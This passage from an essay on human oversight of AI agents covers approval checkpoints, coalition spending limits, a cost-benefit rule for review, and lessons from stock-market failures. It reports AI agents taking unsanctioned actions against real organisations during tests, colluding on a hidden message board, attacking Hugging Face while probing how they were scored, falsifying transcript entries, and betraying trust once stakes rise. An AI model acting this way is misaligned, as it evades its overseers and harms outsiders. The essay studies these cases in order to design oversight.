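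Bargaining requires some disclosure, and human negotiators also reveal things by accident. The four hospitals' agents could not have found the discount for 1,000 pumps without telling each other how many they needed. Having a person approve every message would not help much, because each of the five questions about price looks harmless by itself.

The proposal is wrong to leave negotiations unsupervised, because an agent can reveal a patient's record or a trade secret during one. Such a disclosure is hard to reverse and can do great harm, so it is a high-stakes action by the proposal's own definition.

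### A total that no member's limit catches

The four hospitals' agents commit $800,000 without asking anyone for approval, because each agent compares only its own $200,000 share with its $300,000 limit. Ten hospitals with the same limit each could together commit $3 million without approval, and 50 could commit $15 million.

A purchasing manager might reply that nothing went wrong. Each hospital got the pumps it needed and saved money. For the order as described, that is right, and a rule that stopped every joint purchase would throw the saving away. The total matters when the terms or the circumstances are a little different:

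- The contract could make each hospital answerable for the whole order. If the other three failed to pay, a hospital whose agent had counted $200,000 would owe $800,000.
- The discount could reward waste. If each hospital needed only 225 pumps, 900 pumps at 10% off would cost $810,000, but 1,000 at 20% off would cost $800,000. The agents would save $10,000 by ordering 100 pumps that none of the four needs. In a shortage, some other hospital would go without them.
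- One agent could join several groups. Five coalitions in an afternoon, at $200,000 each, would commit its hospital to $1 million, with every purchase below the limit.

A hospital can fix the last of these on its own by limiting what its agent spends per day as well as per order. But it cannot detect the 100 surplus pumps from its own share of 25, which looks like ordinary caution.

The hospital example is invented, but the petrol stations show that some effects appear only in a group. An auditor who tested one station's software against a competitor that still set prices the old way might have found nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that interactions between agents can cause failures beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

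In the pump order, each hospital's spending limit worked as its managers had written it. No agent broke a rule or split a purchase to stay under a limit, which employees sometimes do and auditors know to look for. A single limit for the whole coalition would have caught the order, provided that each agent knew the total and reported it truthfully.

### An approver who sees only the agents' account

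Suppose the joint order does reach a person, with a summary from the hospital's agent: "Four hospitals, 1,000 pumps, 20% below list price." The summary could be accurate but omit that each hospital is liable for the full $800,000, or that a second supplier's offer arrived a minute later. An agent that takes the first proposal it receives, as most did in the simulated market, cannot report better offers it never looked for. Without this information, the approver can refuse the order but has little basis for doing so.

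Agents can also do things their principal did not ask for, which is more serious than leaving something out, and the principal then has to find out in some other way. This happened to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet against real people and organisations. Most came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest from one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

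One of these attempts ended when a human maintainer, someone who decides which changes go into a software project, rejected the malicious code. This is good evidence for the first half of the proposal, since a person at the point of commitment stopped something harmful. The result was better than in the test of Claude Code users, most of whom approved a dangerous command. But we cannot tell from one rejection how many maintainers would have done the same. The maintainer also had the code to examine, and had no obligation to the people running the test.

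The people running the test found out more slowly. The activity went on from 25 to 28 July, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. No agent had asked for approval. The security team could see the network traffic and the maintainer could judge the code, so neither had to rely on an agent's description of its own work. An approver at a hospital would need similar evidence, such as the supplier's own copy of the terms.

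AISI reasonably asks readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. The legal news service Out-Law lists some of the factors AISI thinks may have contributed. AISI had disabled some of the models' cybersecurity safeguards to measure their full abilities, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there.

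So the rate of ten runs in 122, or 8%, does not estimate how often a purchasing agent would misbehave. The missing prohibitions are less reassuring, because ordinary companies also leave things out of their instructions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not expected behaviour this severe and saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". A hospital's purchasing department would be less prepared for such surprises than AISI, which specialises in testing dangerous models.

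### Groups with a purpose nobody gave them

The agents in the proposal form coalitions to carry out their principals' wishes, but in July 2026 a much larger group formed for a purpose of its own. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including an unreleased research model, and had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and supposedly isolated from the others. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents given those tasks discovered each other while looking for other ways to get a passing mark.

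METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the tests were scored.

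Nobody at OpenAI had designed the group's organisation. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and many of the recipients passed work on. Some agents put the group's interests ahead of the work their principal had assigned, taking part in experiments that risked their own tasks to produce information for the group.

Nobody could have read the messages and files as fast as they arrived, which was about one every six seconds on average for five days. If each contained 60 words, a person reading four words a second would need more than seven 40-hour weeks to read them all. METR's three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, although only on a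 small scale.

People did have warnings. The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report with Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk the company gave in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a test; staff on call investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
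| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal service and takes it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents; OpenAI gets in touch to ask whether the attack has affected it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
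| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about its findings and realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its agents, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had done so. The alert of 27 June came 23 days before OpenAI made the connection. It concerned an earlier test, but the staff who investigated it found that agents were using an internal service as a message board. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of those messages by early July.

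OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes a serious case that these conditions were unusual. The models were operating under reduced safeguards. The research model that drove most of the activity was never meant for release, and OpenAI believes the guardrails in its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. At most about 6% of the agents launched were on the message board. The incident gives a hospital no reason to expect its purchasing agent to attack anyone.

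The reply explains the agents' conduct better than it explains the delay. Staff had seen agents exchanging messages and judged that the test could continue, and restoring the models' safeguards would not have changed that judgement. OpenAI also had advantages that the hospitals would lack. It was the principal of every agent involved and could collect all their records, but each hospital would have only its own agent's records. OpenAI had also forbidden its agents to communicate with each other, so any message between them was a sign of trouble, whereas under the proposal such messages would be normal.

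Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The attack in the OpenAI case had no step at which an agent would have stopped to ask for permission. A checkpoint protects against such a group of agents only if they have no other way to act on the outside world.

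### What if most bargaining is harmless?

Most agent activity is probably harmless. In Anthropic's office market, the most memorable failure was the purchase of a second snowboard. In AISI's tests, 112 of 122 runs included no unsanctioned action, even with safeguards disabled. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalising all coordination would make agents too cautious to cooperate when it is useful.

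They also doubt that current detection methods can reliably tell the two apart. If four hospitals' agents agreed to buy pumps together at $800 each, and four suppliers' agents agreed not to sell below $800, the two groups would exchange much the same kinds of messages. The difference is who ends up paying, and that may not appear in the messages.

This is a strong argument against making people approve each message, but a weaker one for watching only the final act, because much of the harm described here does not come from a few bad messages among thousands of good ones. In the pricing experiments, every price was a reasonable response to the last one, yet prices still ended up too high, and counting the share of harmless messages would not have revealed the problem.

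Changing the checkpoint could fix some of these failures. An organisation can count the coalition's total instead of its own share, and show the approver the contract instead of the agent's summary. But even a well-designed checkpoint at the end cannot undo the disclosure of a secret or lower a price that every seller has already matched. To deal with those failures, somebody has to limit what the agents know before they start bargaining, or review many transactions together afterwards.

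## Which actions should wait for a person?

An agent should wait for a person when the review is likely to prevent more loss than it costs in staff time and delay. If one joint order in 200 were wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would save the four hospitals an average of $2,400 by checking their $800,000 order. A worn-out reviewer might save them $200, which may not cover the cost of the review. The length of an action also matters, because a person can't watch over a payment that finishes in milliseconds the way they can watch over a power plant.

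### The criteria in use

Most advice on this question draws on five criteria. The table compares how Reid and colleagues and the human oversight principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus apply them. The last column gives a weakness of each criterion.

| Criterion | Singapore Consensus | Reid and colleagues | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | "risk" | "high-impact" actions | a small action may be one of hundreds |
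| Reversibility | yes | "irreversible" actions | a refund may exist on paper but take months to obtain |
| Effect on outsiders | partly, as "sensitivity" | partly, as "external" actions | a change to an internal drug schedule can still harm a patient |
| Novelty | through a Singapore government framework it cites, as "outlier behaviour" | "novel" actions | in an agent's first week, everything is novel |
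| The agent's own uncertainty | as something agents can report | "low-confidence" actions | language models often misstate their confidence |

The two also combine the criteria differently. Reid and colleagues would send an action to a person if it meets any criterion, and leave low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. The Singapore Consensus tells organisations to weigh risk, reversibility and complexity together, then choose between approval, live monitoring, review in batches and help from AI. A $30 order from a new supplier is both external and novel, so it would go to a person under Reid and colleagues' approach but probably not under the Singapore Consensus. Reid and colleagues' approach also creates more work than it seems to. If each criterion independently applied to 5% of an agent's actions, 23% of actions would meet at least one.

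The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, handles different types of action. The agent asks the user to confirm any action with real-world consequences, works on sensitive sites such as email only while the user watches, and declines some high-risk tasks altogether. Lists of reasons to ask a person tend to leave out this last option, but some actions are too dangerous to depend on whether a reviewer is paying attention.

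### A rule for deciding

Criteria alone do not settle how large a loss has to be, or how much a review is worth. A simple rule does. Ask a person when

p × L × d > c + D

where

- p is the chance that the action is wrong;
- L is the loss that nobody could recover afterwards;
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error;
- c is the cost of the review;
- D is the cost of the delay.

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average, and most of the criteria help estimate it. Size, reversibility and effect on outsiders change L, while novelty and uncertainty are reasons to think p is high.

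For the joint order, suppose that p is 0.5%, that a wrong order would lose the whole $800,000, and that d is 0.6. The review then prevents an expected loss of 0.005 × $800,000 × 0.6 = $2,400. Suppose also that reading the contract takes $400 of staff time and that waiting carries a 0.5% chance of losing the $200,000 discount, an expected loss of $1,000. The review costs $1,400 in total, which is less than $2,400, so the agents should ask.

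The answer changes with the quality of the reviewer:

| Reviewer | d | Loss prevented | Worth $1,400? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, with the full contract | 0.9 | $3,600 | yes |
| As assumed above | 0.6 | $2,400 | yes |
| Overloaded, half as good | 0.3 | $1,200 | no |
| Like the average tester in Anthropic's Claude Code study | 0.136 | $544 | no |
| Like those testers after 50 or more requests | 0.05 | $200 | no |

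Below a d of 0.35, the review costs more than it saves. Overload also increases D, because the order spends longer in the queue.

The order is still risky when the answer in the table is "no". Without a useful review, the hospitals face an expected loss of $4,000 (p × L) and must improve the review, reduce the possible loss or give up the order. Reducing the loss can help more than finding a better reviewer. If the supplier took back unwanted pumps for a 15% fee, L would fall to $120,000 and the expected loss to $600, even without a review. When the problem is overload, Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

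Trivial requests also cost money by tiring reviewers. Suppose that 50 of them lower d from 0.6 to 0.3 by the time the joint order arrives. The hospitals' expected loss on that order rises by $1,200, or $24 per trivial request. Reviewing a $500 order with the same p and a d of 0.6 prevents an average loss of only $1.50, one-sixteenth of the $24.

Reviewers also refuse good orders, and the rule omits the cost of this unless D includes it. If a reviewer wrongly refused 1% of good joint orders, and each refusal lost the $200,000 discount, the average cost would be $1,990, more than the $1,000 net benefit calculated for the review. Planted errors measure only what reviewers miss, so an organisation should also recheck a sample of the orders they refused.

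The rule is least reliable where p is a guess, as it is for any new agent. It also works badly for harm that can't be measured in money, such as the exposure of a patient's record. And when outsiders bear the harm, an organisation that counts only its own losses will set L too low. For all these actions, it is better to require a person's approval every time or to forbid the action entirely.

### Which form of oversight fits which action?

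Continuous supervision works if the action lasts longer than a person needs to notice a problem, judge it and step in, and if the damage done in the meantime is tolerable. Suppose an agent takes eight hours to move 2,000,000 patient records to a new system, and after ten minutes an employee sees that the dates of birth are wrong. She stops the agent when it has moved about 42,000 records, or 2%, and the originals still exist. But if the agent's last step is to delete the old database, that step happens too quickly for anyone to intervene, so it needs its own approval checkpoint.

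Watching an agent is of little use when it can do harm faster than a person can intervene. Reid and colleagues mention a case in which the director of alignment at Meta watched her OpenClaw agent delete all her emails.

| Action | How long it lasts | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Running a boiler plant | indefinitely | continuous supervision, with alarms |
| Moving 2,000,000 records | eight hours | continuous supervision, and a checkpoint before deleting the originals |
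| Paying a new supplier | milliseconds | approval beforehand, or a clearance period |
| Sending a patient's record to another organisation | milliseconds | approval beforehand, because nothing can recall it |
| Reordering gloves at an agreed price | milliseconds | a spending limit, a right to return goods and review in batches |
| Changing prices all day | milliseconds for each change, months for the series | a preset price range, and regular review of the whole series |

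A stop button alone may not be enough. Shutting down a plant's boiler abruptly can do damage, so the operator also needs ways to slow it or change how it runs. The Singapore Consensus recommends a similar range of responses for agents, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and, finally, terminating it.

When an action takes milliseconds, people can authorise it beforehand, hold it before it takes effect, or reverse it later. Each option has a weakness. Prior authorisation, for example, can go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly lets its agent spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. It should have checked again before closing the deal.

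Holding an action helps only if somebody looks at it before the hold ends. A one-hour clearance period that begins at 3 a.m. gives no protection if the purchasing office opens at 9 a.m. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents restate the terms in a fixed format before they commit, which would give the person something short to check. Reversal works best if the two sides have agreed on it in advance.

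### Small orders that add up

An agent could buy the 1,000 pumps in 40 orders of $20,000. Reviewing one order would cost $400 and prevent an average loss of $60, so the rule would let each order through. Yet the 40 orders together carry the same expected loss as the single large one. If the agent has misread the specification, all 40 are also likely to be wrong.

The remedy is to apply the rule to the whole series by reviewing the plan once and limiting the running total. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a design with such limits. One component checks each action as it happens and can allow it, block it, alter it or send it to a person. Another examines the combined history of all the agents, where a series of small steps becomes visible. One sample configuration limits an entire group of agents to a total of $1, 180 seconds and 40 calls to a language model,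 and starting more agents does not raise these limits.

A limit over a fixed period does not cap the total over a longer one. An agent that may commit $300,000 a day can commit $1.5 million in a working week. An organisation therefore needs limits for each task and each supplier as well as for each day.

Coalitions have the same problem across several organisations, and honest accounting does not solve it. Each hospital's share is $200,000, so a review prevents an average loss of $600 for that hospital. The review costs the hospital $650, made up of $400 in staff time and $250 for its quarter of the whole order's $1,000 expected delay cost. Each hospital would therefore decide not to ask for a review, although a single review on behalf of all four is worth $1,000 more than it costs.

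The hospitals should treat the coalition as one actor. Before committing, each agent would compare the coalition's $800,000 total with its own hospital's $300,000 limit, and stop. It should also compare that limit with the most its hospital could owe if the other members failed to pay. If three of the hospitals formed a new coalition with a fifth hospital an hour later, their agents should add the two orders together. Otherwise, a group could avoid the limit by disbanding and starting again.

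Somebody then has to decide how many of the hospitals should review the order. The table is based on the assumptions that the reviews happen at the same time and cost $400 each, that the delay costs $1,000 in total, and that any reviewer can stop the order.

| Reviewers | Chance that someone catches an error | Loss prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | $2,400 | $1,400 | $1,000 |
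| Two, judging independently | 84% | $3,360 | $1,800 | $1,560 |
| Four, judging independently | 97% | $3,898 | $2,600 | $1,298 |
| Four, all misled by the same summary | 60% | $2,400 | $2,600 | –$200 |

Two independent reviewers do better than four, and four who read the same misleading summary do worse than one. This all depends on agents honestly reporting the coalition's total.

### When waiting does the harm

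Suppose a hospital's vaccine refrigerator fails, and the stock loses $2,000 in value every minute. If a person takes ten minutes to respond to the agent's request to move the cooling to a backup unit, the delay costs $20,000 (D). Even if the agent were wrong 5% of the time and each mistake cost $5,000, a review that catches 60% of mistakes (d = 0.6) would save an average of only $150. The agent should act and tell somebody immediately.

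The same arithmetic is easy to abuse. A supplier's agent might say that the $200,000 discount expires in 30 seconds. If the hospitals' agents counted this as a cost of delay, any seller could bypass the checkpoint by inventing a deadline. The hospitals should count only delay costs they can verify themselves, such as by reading a thermometer, rather than rely on the seller's word.

The emergency actions an agent can take without approval should be chosen in advance and limited to steps that prevent things from getting worse, such as switching to a backup, isolating a computer or pausing a payment. An agent that detects fraud could then freeze an account without asking, but it would need approval to send the money somewhere else.

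Each checkpoint also needs a rule for what the agent does if nobody answers. The agent should not make a purchase without a reply, since missing a discount usually does less harm than signing a bad contract. In an emergency, it should take the protective action without waiting any longer.

### Agents that classify their own actions

An agent can estimate p and L, but the misunderstanding that makes an action harmful can also make the action look safe to the agent. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will classify deleting it as low-risk and reversible, and go ahead. A rule that relies on the agent's own label will therefore fail when the hospital most needs it.

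An agent's own judgment about when to consult a person may still be useful. Anthropic found that its programming agent stops to ask questions more often as tasks become more complex, and some of those questions may concern problems that no fixed rule covers. So the agent's classification of an action should be able to add a check but never remove one.

In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the person who configures the system decides which actions always require approval, while the agents may request a review of anything else. In their sample configuration, every attempt to write a note triggers a mandatory checkpoint, regardless of how the agent assesses the note. If the coordinating program requests wider permissions, a separate monitor with fixed rules compares the request with the configuration, which the coordinating program cannot change.

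Fixed rules can identify a payment or a deletion, but they cannot reliably detect whether a paragraph reveals a trade secret. Luo and Leon-Garcia would use learned classifiers or language models for such judgements, though they accept that these can be wrong. They ran 150 trials of their prototype, with a script that approved every request in place of a human reviewer. The trials showed that the software stops at the checkpoints, but they did not test how well a person would review the requests.

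### The Oversight Game

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the decision as a game between an agent and a person. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee.

| | The person trusts | The person oversees |
|---|---|---|
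| **The agent acts** | the proposed action goes ahead | the proposed action goes ahead |
| **The agent asks** | the proposed action goes ahead | the person can replace the action or shut the system down |

Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting, the person does not lose by it. The proof is short. Write each side's total expected reward as a shared part, Φ, plus a private part that its own choices cannot affect:

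Agent's reward = Φ + a part that depends only on the person's choices

Person's reward = Φ + a part that depends only on the agent's choices

When the agent switches from asking to acting, the private part of its payoff stays the same, so any gain it makes must come from Φ. The person receives the same increase in Φ. If the private part of the person's payoff does not fall, the person gains at least as much as the agent and so cannot be worse off.

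This depends on two assumptions. The interests of the two sides must fit the formula, which makes the interaction a "potential game" in game theory. The person must also get no separate benefit from being asked, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption. If being asked were itself worth 8 to the person, the switch would leave the person 3 worse off.

That second assumption is doubtful for human overseers, because a reviewer who learns from being asked benefits from it. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people partly to keep up their skills.

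The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The guarantee then follows almost by definition, since whatever is good for one is good for the other. But the designer has to specify beforehand which actions are unsafe, which is the problem the criteria were meant to solve. If private interests add or subtract up to κ from the shared reward at each step, the person can lose at most 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ measures how much the future counts. With γ at 0.99 and κ at $1, the limit is $400, so small conflicts of interest can weaken the guarantee considerably.

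Overman and Bayati first tested the model on a simulated grid. They trained an agent to cross it, then put lava in its path. The agent learned when to ask, a simulated overseer learned when to intervene, and the share of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. The penalty was 50 for touching lava and a combined 0.2 for asking and overseeing. With these values, and assuming that review always works (d = 1 in the decision rule), review is worthwhile for any single step with more than a 0.4% chance of harm.

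They then trained two language models on 114 office-type tasks, such as granting guests access to a smart lock, and tested them on 30 others. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer intervened 99.8% of the time, compared with 3.9% and 2.7% at safe steps. But the overseer was one of the two language models, not a person, and whenever it intervened on request at a risky step, the simulation guaranteed a safe outcome.

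In the model, the person also cannot stop an agent that chooses to act. Overman and Bayati made this choice to study what would make an agent defer on its own. In a hospital, an agent trained this way could usefully supplement a mandatory checkpoint but could not replace it.

### Should an agent earn more freedom?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and colleagues argue that the more control people give an AI agent, the greater the risk to people. They rank systems by autonomy, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to an agent that can write and run new code. They accept that agents are useful but object to fully autonomous ones, because nobody can foresee what they will do. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported about 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error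 by comparing different warning systems.

In the terms of the decision rule, they argue that L has no known limit and p has no reliable estimate, so no saving in time could justify leaving people out. That argument is convincing for an agent with open-ended powers, but less so for one that can only spend $500 on gloves from an approved supplier, because its worst mistake is known. The example also suggests how people should review such decisions, since the people in it caught the error by consulting a source other than the computer that made it.

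The Singapore Consensus instead advises relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. Reid and colleagues raise the similar possibility that an organisation could judge an agent by its work over time, as it would an apprentice. They note that the comparison is imperfect, because an employer can discipline an apprentice and hold her answerable, while an agent has nothing to lose. A person must therefore remain responsible for the agent.

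An agent's record is more useful for deciding whether to review frequent, small actions than rare, large ones. If an agent has made no errors in n similar actions, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Suppose that reviewing a $500 order costs $5, including the cost of delay, and that d is 0.6. The review stops being worthwhile once p is below 1.7%. Establishing that would take about 180 orders without an error, or nine working days for an agent that places 20 orders a day. For the $800,000 joint order, p would have to be below 0.29%, which would take about 1,000 orders without an error, or 85 years at one such order a month.

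An agent's good record can justify giving it freedom in small, frequent actions but hardly ever in large, rare ones. Success in buying gloves is weak evidence that an agent can handle joint contracts for pumps. Reid and colleagues describe a bargaining strategy, "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust in small deals and breaks its word when the stakes are highest. A hospital should therefore be wary of trusting another organisation's agent in a large deal because it kept its word in small ones.

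An agent's record is also only as reliable as the checks on its work, because undetected errors count as successes. The record applies to one version of the agent, so if the developer replaces the language model, the count should start again. Since an organisation may run many copies of the same agent, a fault in the new version could appear in all of them at once.

Permission should therefore be easy to withdraw, and staff should keep checking a random sample after granting it. Suppose they check one glove order in ten, and an update raises the error rate to 5%. If d is 0.6, they would catch the first error after about 330 orders on average, or 17 working days. By then the agent would have placed about 17 bad orders worth $8,300, which a hospital could absorb.

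## How do stock markets, aircraft and air defences handle decisions too fast for people?

Stock exchanges, airlines and armies have for decades used machines that act too fast for people to judge each action as it happens, so in all three fields people set limits beforehand. The fields differ on what a person should do at the last moment. A pilot must follow the collision-avoidance unit even if an air traffic controller gives the opposite instruction, while the US experts who examined the Patriot missile's errors wanted its crews to have more control.

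### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5–6% in minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its executive summary.

The trouble began when a mutual fund, seeking protection against falling share prices, set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index. The fund had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, combining manual trading with programs that accounted for price, time and volume. This time the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

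The fund had set a limit in advance but picked a bad measure. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began trading them with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Under the 9% rule, the fund would sell another 2,430 contracts in response to those trades alone.

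| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts to sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |

The exchange, CME Group, had designed this five-second pause in advance to prevent a cascade of falling prices, and no person had to trigger it. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), by a panel of outside experts, agreed that the pause had worked. But the panel worried that only algorithms could respond in five seconds, and it asked regulators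 to consider a longer second pause in case the first one fails.

A single recovery is weak evidence that the pause worked, and CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard. But the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and prices rose in the six minutes afterwards even as it sold the other 40,000 or so. This suggests that buyers had needed a moment to return.

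Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. They had to work out whether the prices were data errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Others traded by hand and could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

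It was prudent for each firm to stop, but harmful when many stopped at once. Approval checkpoints could have the same effect. If every pump supplier's agent stopped for approval after the same sudden price change, a hospital that needed pumps that hour might find no supplier able to sell them.

The exchanges later repaired some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. They could do this because every trade had taken place under rules that allowed cancellation. But the advisory committee found that uncertainty about which trades would stand had driven firms out of the market.

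Nobody had to misbehave for this to happen. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides by economists who studied the trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three previous days. The journalist Kevin Drum (2010) observed that regulators can at least watch for manipulation, but a large sell order is legitimate. Investigators later found some manipulation too. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash through large orders he intended to cancel, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. How much his orders mattered is still disputed.

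### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in its own software. The SEC describes what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used a program to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed a new version on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. The new version reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. Knight had long since stopped using that function, but it was still on the eighth server. The function originally had a counter that stopped it once an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function without it.

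When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

People had two chances to prevent or limit the loss. From 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior employees noticed a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, and the unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion. Knight's monitoring screen worked only if people watched it, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

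Knight's supervisors were watching continuously and noticed the problem early, but they could not explain it. The account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from, and orders kept flowing while the technology team searched for the cause. At one point the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

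The SEC criticised Knight for having no guidance on when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. A rule to disconnect first and diagnose later would have suited the situation better, since Knight was losing about $10 million for each minute it traded. Under such a rule, staff will sometimes disconnect a healthy system. Deciding how many of these false stops to accept is much easier beforehand than while the system is sending out orders.

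Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market. The SEC found that Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether its systems could send erroneous orders in other ways.

### Limits, pauses and kill functions

The SEC had adopted the US rule that Knight broke, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that block duplicate orders, orders above preset price or size limits, and orders that would take a customer or the broker over a total credit or capital limit. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering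 what would happen if the order-splitting program failed. The effectiveness of a legal duty to have limits therefore depends on how thoroughly firms look for ways that orders could get past the limits.

Circuit breakers pause trading automatically when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. US exchanges introduced market-wide ones after the crash of October 1987 and revised them after 2010. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which sets EU rules for firms that trade by algorithm, has applied since January 2018. The table lists the main controls in the US and the EU.

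| Control | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits (US, EU) | an order above a limit the firm has set | the order never reaches the market |
| Single-stock price bands (US) | 15 seconds at the edge of a band, usually 5% either way for large companies' shares | a five-minute pause |
| Market-wide circuit breaker (US) | the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day | a 15-minute halt, except late in the day |
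| The same, highest level | the index falls 20% | the market closes for the day |
| Repeat limit (EU) | a trading strategy has run a preset number of times | the system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Real-time alert (EU) | unexpected trading by an algorithm | staff receive an alert within five seconds |
| Kill function (EU) | a decision by the firm | the firm cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders |

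Knight's figures show what the two EU rules at the bottom of the table could achieve. Suppose an alert had arrived after five seconds and an employee had taken another 26 to read it, judge it and press stop, as in the earlier timeline. The server would have made about 46,000 trades instead of four million, and if losses had built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $5 million instead of $460 million. The kill function would not have undone those trades, and it would have helped only if the employee had been allowed to use it before finding the cause.

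The design of a pause also matters. The first single-stock circuit breakers, in 2010, stopped trading for at least five minutes after a 10% move. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee noted that a single mistaken trade could trigger one, and that trading stayed halted even if buyers had already returned. It backed the current system, in which trading continues within a price band and stops only if the price stays at the edge of the band. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause for futures outside US trading hours when the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour.

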